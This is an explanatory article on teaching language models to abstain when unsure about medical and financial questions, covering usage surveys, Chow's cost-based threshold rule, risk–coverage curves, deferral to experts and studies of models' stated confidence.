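# Teaching language models when to abstain from medical and financial advice

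## What abstention is and why models guess instead

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question because its answer would probably be wrong or because the available facts do not justify one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, often give fluent, specific answers with little basis instead. When such an answer is plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. Teaching models to abstain is one remedy, and it matters most in areas where people act on what they read, such as medicine and personal finance.

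A parent might ask a chatbot how many millilitres of liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a feverish toddler. The right dose depends on the child's weight, and the right volume depends on the strength of the syrup, which can be twice as high in one product as in another. A chatbot that assumes both without saying so may recommend double the right amount. Similarly, a 56-year-old American who has just lost a job might ask whether they can withdraw retirement savings without a tax penalty. They generally can if the money is still in that employer's 401(k) plan. If they have moved it to an individual retirement account, they will usually owe an extra 10%, and a confident "yes" could cost them thousands of dollars.

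Many people ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults: 34% ever use a chatbot for health, 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of these users found the information unhelpful, though people may also find a wrong diagnosis helpful. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, put monthly use at 29% in June, up from 17% two years earlier. In another KFF survey, reported by TribLive, 58% of those who had used AI for advice on physical health then consulted a professional, but a large minority apparently did not.

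Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice are less certain. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a Gallup poll from the spring of 2026 in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. TD Bank surveyed 2,500 consumers and found that 55% had asked a language model for financial advice, up from 10% a year before, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. Gallup's lower figure is safer to rely on because its 5,075 respondents came from a probability-based panel. Among people who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 29% told NerdWallet, a personal finance company, that it had hurt their finances, and 39% said it had helped.

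### Abstaining and its neighbours

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query. It includes a flat "I cannot assist", a cautious answer with a disclaimer, and an admission of not knowing. This breadth suits a survey of a scattered literature but is less useful for judging a medical or financial system, because these replies have different causes and different consequences for the user.

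Take the parent's question again. A model that abstains declines to name a dose, and ideally explains why. A model that hedges names one and marks it as doubtful ("probably about 5 ml, but check the label"), so the parent still leaves with a number. A clarifying question about the child's weight and the strength on the bottle postpones the answer, and may make a good one possible. Deferral passes the question to somebody else, such as a pharmacist, or to another system. (A line at the end of an answer telling the parent to consult a doctor is not deferral in this sense, since no doctor has received the question.)

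Refusing a harmful request is largely separate from abstaining. A model may have all the information it needs to help a user forge a prescription and still refuse, because the refusal does not depend on its chance of being wrong. A better-informed model should abstain less often but refuse to help with forgery as often as before. A test that counts abstentions and refusals together therefore cannot show whether a model has become better at identifying questions it cannot answer reliably.

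### Three grounds for abstaining

Wen and colleagues look at the decision to abstain from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. In their formal version, a system designer supplies a function for each, with values between 0 and 1. These measure how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. If any value is 0, the system abstains fully, so it abstains on an unanswerable query even when the model is confident in its response. If all three are 1, it answers. For anything in between, the designer chooses a rule for combining them.

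The query and model perspectives apply almost unchanged to medical and financial advice. Sometimes nobody could answer the question as asked. Until the 56-year-old names the type of account, the right answer could be "yes" or "no", and a larger model would be no better able to choose. Researchers call such a question underspecified. Nobody could answer questions about the unknowable either, such as whether a given share will be worth more in a year.

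In other cases the question is complete and has a correct answer, but the model has not learned it. A patient might ask whether a rarely prescribed drug interacts with a particular herbal remedy, or a saver might ask what exit fee an obscure fund charges. More training data or a web search could remove this reason to abstain.

The human values perspective fits less well. Wen and colleagues use the term to cover safety, privacy, fairness and requests for the model's personal opinions, but an adviser also needs permission to give advice. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot which fund to put a pension into, and the bank has no authority to give personal recommendations that way, the system should decline even though the model might have every relevant fact and a sound answer. Morga notes that certified financial planners have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice and that AI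 tools have none. "There's no AI that is a fiduciary", said the planner Bobbi Rebell, using the term for someone legally bound to act in the client's interest. Measuring the model's confidence will not detect this kind of limit, so somebody has to write it down as a rule.

### Ten answers

An invented example introduces most of the terms used to judge abstention. A model drafts answers to ten medical questions and gives each answer a confidence score, which can be any number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct. The system answers when the score reaches a threshold, here 60%, and otherwise abstains.

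| Confidence score | Drafted answers | Right | Wrong | At a threshold of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | The system answers |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 | The system abstains |

These scores are perfectly calibrated because 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right, as are 40% of those scored at 40%. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is 50%. Selective risk, the error rate on the questions it answers, is 20%. Without a threshold, coverage would be 100% and the error rate 40%.

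The system has avoided three errors but has also withheld two correct answers. Abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly is called over-abstention. These two cases are a fifth of all the questions but a third of those the model would have answered correctly, so it is worth checking which total a published over-abstention rate uses.

A threshold helps a model abstain only if its scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. If the model had given all ten answers a score of 60%, its calibration would again be perfect, since six of the ten are right, but no threshold could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same case of a constant 60% to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which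 is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why training and testing produce guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation of why models guess. The explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would produce some errors even if that text contained none.

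Their proof compares writing a valid statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The model itself serves as the judge: it accepts a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above a fixed cut-off, one divided by the number of possible errors. The test consists half of valid statements and half of random errors. The result is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

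Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the rate at which it misjudges validity. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. The factor of two arises because only half of the judging test consists of errors. If the model accepts a fraction *m* of all possible errors, it must generate errors at a rate of at least *m*, but accepting them adds only *m*/2 to its error rate on the test.

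When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't judge whether a statement is true unless the fact was in its training text, and its judgment is unreliable if the fact appeared there only once. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A side effect described in only one case report is presumably the same kind of fact.

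None of this forces a finished product to guess. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" points out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Later training could push a model some way in that direction. The paper argues that it has not gone further because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

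Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The system with the 60% threshold would score four out of ten on such a test. Without the threshold, it would score six and rank higher, but it would give its users four wrong answers instead of one.

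Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. It allowed some credit for abstaining, but its rubric could score an abstention below a passable answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state a penalty for errors large enough to make abstaining worthwhile. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that a few benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience and FACTS, now account for abstention in their scoring.

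Grading by accuracy alone can hide a large difference between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions of the subjects they were asked about 38.8% of the time, so they would tie on accuracy. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, almost entirely because Llama abstained on many more.

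The theory covers only questions with a fixed right answer. One acknowledged limitation is that it leaves out hidden context, as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. The 56-year-old's question about retirement savings therefore falls outside the theory, although right-or-wrong grading gives no more credit for a clarifying question than for abstaining. The theory also treats all errors as equally serious, so a doubled dose counts the same as a wrong birthday.

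### Whether better incentives would be enough

Some critics doubt that changing the tests would reduce guessing much. Wei Xing, in a reply for general readers, argued that users want confident answers to any question, so commercial pressure would keep models guessing whatever the benchmarks rewarded. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) go further and attribute the guessing to the transformer, the design underlying current language models. They argue that a transformer continues text according to statistical patterns, with no internal means of withholding an answer and no representation of what it does not know. They think models can abstain reliably only with an outside checker that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail.

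Experimental evidence suggests that models can withhold an answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on general knowledge questions, with instructions to answer only above 75% confidence. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate, so these models abstain readily but are bad at choosing when.

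The most serious reply to Kalai and colleagues comes from Yona and colleagues, who accept that incentives favour answering but argue that the deeper problem is poor discrimination: models' confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, and GPT-4 reached at best 0.79 on medical questions. These results are well above chance, which is evidence against the view that models have no usable signal of what they don't know. But in a simulation with well-calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss was still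 about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when AUROC was about 0.95 or higher.

Those losses come from simulated data, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the losses for a current model may well be lower. Models will also still guess when tests reward guessing. But the reply weakens the case that fairer scoring would be enough by itself, because a model with a weak confidence score can reduce its errors only by withholding many correct answers. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 already abstained on about half of the questions each in *KGHaluBench*, although how much of that was over-abstention depends on how many of those questions they would have got right. Losing half of the right answers might be tolerable for questions about children's doses, where the parent can ring a pharmacist, but it would make the chatbot close to useless for a user who wants to know what an index fund is.

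## Setting the threshold from the cost of a wrong answer

The 60% threshold in the example of ten answers was arbitrary. A better threshold would depend on what users stand to lose from a wrong answer. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970 for classifiers, which sort inputs such as images or medical records into categories. The rule applies to language models with little change.

### Chow's rule

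Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, while abstaining always costs *c*. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, which means

$$p > 1 - c$$

The costs of separate questions add up, so choosing the lower-cost option for each question also minimizes the total. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) give the example of *c* = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 80%. They point out that the system need not know whether *p* is 88% or 96%, because it would answer either way. An inaccurate confidence score does harm only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold.

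Like most researchers, they assume that *c* is below 0.5, so the system never gives an answer that is more likely wrong than right. A *c* above 0.5 would allow such answers, which may be acceptable in a quiz.

If a right answer also has a cost (or a benefit, which is a negative cost), the system should answer when its probability of error is below

$$\frac{w_r - w_c}{w_e - w_c}$$

where *w<sub>c</sub>*, *w<sub>e</sub>* and *w<sub>r</sub>* are the costs of a correct answer, an error and an abstention. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, give this ratio. Multiplying all three costs by a thousand leaves it unchanged, so a developer needs only their relative sizes.

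Tests and training schemes for language models more often use rewards: +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The average score for answering is then

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, which earns zero, when *p* is above λ/(1+λ). This is Chow's rule again, with *c* = 1/(1+λ). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82. A model trained on these rewards may not learn the matching threshold, but that threshold is still the right one for a system with accurate probabilities.

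| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Equivalent cost of abstaining (*c*) | Threshold | Average score for giving an answer that is 85% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | +0.18 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.00 |

The penalty λ is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. At λ = 0, as in ordinary test grading, the threshold is zero. In the example of ten answers, the five scored at 80% include four right and one wrong, so they earn three points when λ is 1. When λ is 4.5, they lose half a point, and the system should abstain on all ten questions.

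### A withdrawal and a dose

The 56-year-old who lost a job has now named the type of account and wants to withdraw $40,000. If the chatbot wrongly says there is no penalty, they will owe an extra $4,000. If it abstains, they will pay an adviser $300. These costs, and those for the dose below, are invented. Abstaining costs 7.5% as much as a wrong answer, so the chatbot should say "no penalty" only if it is more than 92.5% likely to be right.

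The opposite mistake does less damage. Someone wrongly told to expect a penalty might leave the savings alone and borrow instead, paying perhaps $1,000 in interest. The ratio is now 0.3, so the chatbot can say "you would pay the penalty" when it is more than 70% confident. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states Chow's rule in a form that covers both mistakes: the model abstains when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of abstaining.

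The threshold is higher when the user can easily get the answer elsewhere. If the user could settle the question by calling the plan's administrator, and values the time at $20, the chatbot should be 99.5% sure before it says "no penalty".

Costs are harder to set for the parent asking about paracetamol, because harm to a child and a few minutes on the phone have no common unit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) mentions this problem as a reason to avoid assigning a cost to abstentions. One way around it is to ask how many of the smaller harms would be as bad as the larger one. A parent might be willing to make a hundred calls to a pharmacist to avoid one doubled dose, which would set *c* at 0.01 and the threshold at 99%.

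At three in the morning, the pharmacy may be closed, so abstaining could leave the child feverish until it opens. If the parent considers that delay as bad as ten phone calls, *c* rises to 0.10 and the threshold falls to 90%.

When a chatbot abstains, a parent who can't reach a pharmacist or helpline may guess the dose. If abstaining leaves the child with a 30% chance of a wrong dose, *c* is 0.30 and the threshold is 70%. A chatbot with a 99% threshold would often withhold an answer that is more likely to be right than the parent's guess. The chatbot should still ask for the child's weight and the syrup's strength first.

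*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lets the cost *c*(*x*) differ for each case *x*, so the threshold becomes 1 − *c*(*x*). This is hard to apply because a chatbot seldom has details that affect the cost, such as whether the local pharmacy is open or what the user will do next. Its developers can set typical costs for each kind of question, or have the chatbot ask the user for these details.

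Errors in a dose vary in size, and a miss of a tenth of a millilitre matters much less than a doubled dose. Cheng and colleagues show that if the loss is the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the possible values, and the system should abstain when their variance exceeds *c*(*x*), the cost of abstaining. But if the right dose is equally likely to be 5 ml or 10 ml, depending on the syrup, the average is 7.5 ml, which is wrong for both syrups. A developer therefore has to choose the loss as carefully as the cost of abstaining.

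### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's rule gives the lowest average loss only if *p* is the true probability that the answer is right. In practice this probability is unknown, and a confidence score can be a poor substitute. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.90 to answers that are right only 75% of the time. With λ = 4.5 the threshold is 0.82, so the system gives these answers and loses an average of 0.375 points on each.

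A common remedy is to choose the threshold by trial instead of treating the score as a probability. Developers set aside labelled questions that the model did not see in training, calculate the total score at each possible threshold and keep the threshold with the best total. The table gives invented results for 200 such questions, again with λ = 4.5.

| Confidence score | Drafted answers | Right | Wrong | Points if the system gives these answers |
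|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 60 | 57 | 3 | +43.5 |
| 90% to 95% | 40 | 30 | 10 | −15 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 50 | 50 | −175 |

A threshold of 0.82 lets through the first two groups, for a total of 28.5 points. Raising it to 0.95 increases the total to 43.5. This works even though the scores are miscalibrated, because answers with higher scores are still right more often. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a threshold often needs only a correct ranking. But the top group contains only three errors, so the best threshold could easily differ in another sample, and any guarantee on the error rate has to allow for that.

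For questions with two possible answers, such as whether a pair of drugs interacts dangerously, developers can use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of dangerous pairs that the model correctly flags against the share of harmless pairs that it flags by mistake, at each cut-off for flagging. Tortorella's method, published in 2000, uses the curve to set two cut-offs. The system answers "dangerous" when the model's score is above the upper cut-off, answers "safe" when it is below the lower one, and abstains in between. The cut-offs are set to give the lowest total penalty, and a missed interaction can carry a larger penalty than a false alarm.

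Tortorella's ROC-based method and Chow's rule are equivalent only when the probabilities are true. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend Tortorella's method when the probabilities are estimated, and Guan and colleagues report that ROC-based rules have done better on real data.

All these methods can fail when the questions change. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a single threshold assumes the score is equally reliable for all questions. If answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time on general knowledge but 75% of the time on drug interactions, a threshold tuned on general knowledge will let through too many wrong answers about drugs. Separate thresholds for each subject would help, but each needs its own labelled examples, which in medicine usually means paying clinicians to check answers.

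### Limiting errors or abstentions instead

Many organisations would struggle to quantify how bad an error is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one mistake by the autopilot. They instead set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage within it.

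The opposite approach is to limit abstentions and make as few errors as possible. A clinic that receives 1,000 questions a day and has staff to handle 300 would require 70% coverage and have the model answer the 700 questions it is most likely to get right.

Franc and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are known, assigning a loss to abstentions, limiting selective risk and requiring a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy. The system answers when the expected loss is below a single threshold and abstains when it is above. The three methods differ only in how they find the threshold. Any limit on risk or coverage therefore implies how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. If a bank's error limit produces a confidence threshold of 0.95, the bank is treating a wrong answer as 20 times as bad as an abstention, and it can check whether it agrees with that ratio.

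A limit on the average error rate does not protect each user, though. In the example of ten answers, a 30% limit on selective risk lets the system give the five answers scored at 80% and also give each of the other five with a probability of one in three. It would then give about 6.7 answers on average, two of them wrong, which is exactly 30%. (Franc and colleagues use this kind of random choice when several questions sit right at the threshold.) Anyone who receives one of the extra answers has a 60% chance of being misled, even though the system has met its limit. Similarly, a finance chatbot could offset the errors in reckless tax advice with plenty of easy definitions. Chow's rule doesn't allow this, because it applies to each answer separately.

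Limits on abstentions can have uneven effects too. Guan and colleagues tested an earlier method on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, with an overall abstention limit of 30%. The system abstained on 39% of the 300 poor credit risks but only 26% of the 700 good ones. When they set a separate 30% limit for each group, it abstained on just under 30% of both. It also correctly identified 76% of the poor risks it gave an answer on, up from 45%.

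### The risk–coverage curve

Each threshold produces one combination of coverage and selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. At the right-hand end of the curve, the system answers everything, so the selective risk is the model's error rate. As coverage decreases, the system drops its least confident answers first, so the curve falls toward the left if answers with lower confidence scores are wrong more often.

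El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that there is no general guarantee that the curve will reach zero risk while the system still answers many questions. Even with classifiers that separate two categories with a straight line, a system that must never make a mistake sometimes has to abstain on everything.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how abstaining affected the error rate of a program that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The error rate was about 6.5% when the program answered everything. Abstaining on 4% of the photographs lowered it to 4.9%, and abstaining on 21% lowered it to 0.9%. This trade-off is much better than the one in Yona and colleagues' simulation of a language model with weaker confidence scores.

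The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) condenses it into one number. If *r*(φ) is the selective risk at coverage φ,

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(\varphi)\, d\varphi$$

and lower values are better. For a large set of questions in the same proportions as the example of ten answers, the curve stays at 20% up to half coverage and then climbs to 40%, which gives an area of 0.26. If every answer had the same score, the risk would be 40% throughout and the area 0.40. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would bring it down to 0.09.

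Franc and colleagues interpret the area under the risk-coverage curve as the average selective risk at randomly chosen coverage. A hospital would choose its coverage deliberately, so for a finished product the risk at the chosen threshold matters more. The area is mainly useful for comparing confidence scores before anyone has chosen a threshold.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to errors among the most confident answers. Such an error counts at almost every level of coverage, and it raises the risk most at low coverage, where there are few other answers to dilute it. They propose dividing the number of errors by the number of all questions, not just those answered, before taking the area. In the example of ten answers, this makes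 the risk at the 60% threshold 10% instead of 20%. The change altered the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. Extra weight on confident errors may suit medicine, where they could be the hardest for a user to spot, but a developer should choose that weight deliberately.

Many studies of language models report a single score at a single threshold, so readers sometimes cannot tell which model abstains better. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

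| | Answers 5% of questions | Answers 80% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Average score at λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Average score at λ = 9 | 0.045 | 0 |

The second model has higher overall accuracy, but the first has a lower hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues trace this to how the two measures score abstentions. An abstention counts as a wrong answer under accuracy and as a right one under the hallucination rate. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy scores an abstention halfway between a wrong answer and a right one, which is the same as setting λ to 1. As the penalty increases, the first model overtakes the second at a λ of about 8.4.

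None of this shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, and a model can lower its hallucination rate just by withholding answers at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models' selective risk at the same coverage.

### Deferring to an expert

Chow's rule does not consider what happens to a question after the system abstains. If it goes to a pharmacist, the cost of abstaining depends on how likely the pharmacist is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, build this into the rule. When errors by the model and the expert cost the same and asking the expert is free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on that question. If asking has a cost *d*, and the expert is right with probability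 *q*, the system should answer only when

$$p > q - d$$

If a pharmacist gives the right children's dose 97% of the time and asking has a cost of 0.02, the threshold is 95%. If the pharmacist is right only 70% of the time about an obscure herbal remedy, the threshold for that question falls to 68%. The parent with nobody to ask is a special case in which the parent serves as the "expert" and is right 70% of the time. If deferring always has the same total cost, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

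A developer could estimate *p* and *q* separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single classifier with an extra output that means "defer". Their training data record both the correct label and the expert's decision for each case. When the expert was wrong, training rewards only the correct label. When the expert was right, it rewards both the correct label and deferral, so the classifier can leave those cases to the expert.

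Training a model together with the option to defer helps most when the model is too limited to learn everything. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, while a simple model can learn only the smaller one. A model trained alone fits both groups badly, but one trained with the option to defer can learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

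The method was tested on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the X-ray experts were simulated. To use it for a medical chatbot, developers would need a record of how pharmacists or doctors had answered many of the same questions. They would also have to make sure an expert was available, because a model that has learned to leave the larger group of questions to an expert may do badly if it has to answer them itself.

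## Getting a confidence score, from the model's words or from elsewhere

Developers need a confidence score to compare with any threshold they set. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is. They can also calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to words, from how often it gives the same answer when asked a question several times, or from its internal activations. These scores often disagree, so developers have to test them before relying on one.

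### Calibration and ranking

The constant score of 60% was perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking answers, and a score can also have the opposite fault. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. If bin *b* holds *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* answers,

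$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures only ranking and counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half. The table applies all three to the example of ten answers, six of them right. The first row has the original scores, and the other two have invented alternatives.

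| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five answers (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 98% for the six right answers, 92% for the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The scores in the last row rank the answers perfectly but are badly calibrated, because every answer scored at 92% is wrong. If a wrong answer costs 4.5 points, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 82%, so the system gives all ten answers and scores −12 points. A developer who instead tests thresholds on labelled questions will find that any threshold between 92% and 98% allows the six right answers and none of the wrong ones, for +6 points. Chow's rule fails here because it treats the scores as true probabilities. Tuning the threshold only requires that right answers score higher than wrong ones.

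Labelled questions can also repair the calibration in the last row, by changing 98% to 100% and 92% to 0%. They can't help with the constant 60%, because every answer would still have the same score. Training can also improve calibration without improving ranking. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with a reward for calibration, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

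The Brier score mixes the two qualities. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected score is

$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so a model gains nothing on average by exaggerating. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term is small when answers are almost certainly right, so an accurate model can get a better Brier score than a less accurate one that is equally well calibrated. ECE has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, 92% and 98% fall into the same bin, and the ECE in the last row drops from 0.38 to 0.36.

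### Asking the model

Early studies of stated confidence were encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, and separately Lin, Hilton and Evans, showed that language models could express calibrated confidence under the right conditions. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that chatbots trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, although simple prompts still produced overconfidence. Asking for stated confidence also takes almost no extra computation and works with any chatbot, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities users can't see.

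*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more mixed results. It has 200 new multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter test spatial reasoning and a quarter test precise arithmetic. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book. The rest ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right.

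| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse, including Flash-Lite, which is newer than several models that beat it. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was better calibrated than any model, as measured by ECE.

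The best models did well, but the questions may have made this easier than it would be in medicine or finance. A model can probably recognise that it has no way of knowing the colour of a kiosk, but it is harder to recognise that it has only half learned a drug interaction. The scoring also treats any reply without a usable answer as a random guess at 25%. Many of these replies were refusals to quote copyrighted books, so a copyright refusal scores the same as an honest guess.

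Ranking matters more for setting a tuned threshold. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for answers and confidence on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. AUROC, which measures ranking, ran from 0.498, no better than chance, for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Yona and colleagues' simulated system still lost more than a quarter of its right answers at 0.85, a higher AUROC than any of these models reached.

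Across the 33 models, stated confidence worked best on applied and professional subjects (average AUROC 0.750) and worst on natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on the applied subjects and only 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli warns that most differences between subjects for a single model are unreliable, because strong models make few errors in each subject. Gemini's gap, however, is too large to be sampling noise.

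Models also use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of the ratings from each of six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 to 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. No threshold can separate answers that share the top rating, so a system relying on these ratings could not have brought its selective risk below about 21%. The model was right on 78% of all the questions, so a rating of 100 carried almost no information. That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for the same model, so their AUROC figures need some caution.

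### Confidence in the answer or commitment to it

A model's stated confidence might partly measure something other than the chance that its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models in two stages. A model first answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate step that didn't mention abstaining. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to an imaginary user or to reply "I don't know".

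The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option predicted both about equally well. In the four models that did not reason before answering, this probability also predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the ratings.

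The gap of 0.16 could arise even if the ratings are genuine estimates of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off will have confidence that predicts abstention very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Part of the rating therefore seems to reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer, regardless of the evidence for it. This argument assumes that the option probabilities capture most of the evidence, which is less plausible for models that reason at length.

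If a system lets the model decide when to abstain, the model can follow its stated confidence and still abstain on the wrong questions. All eight models abstained more often on questions they got wrong than on questions they got right, but the difference was only 3 to 26 percentage points.

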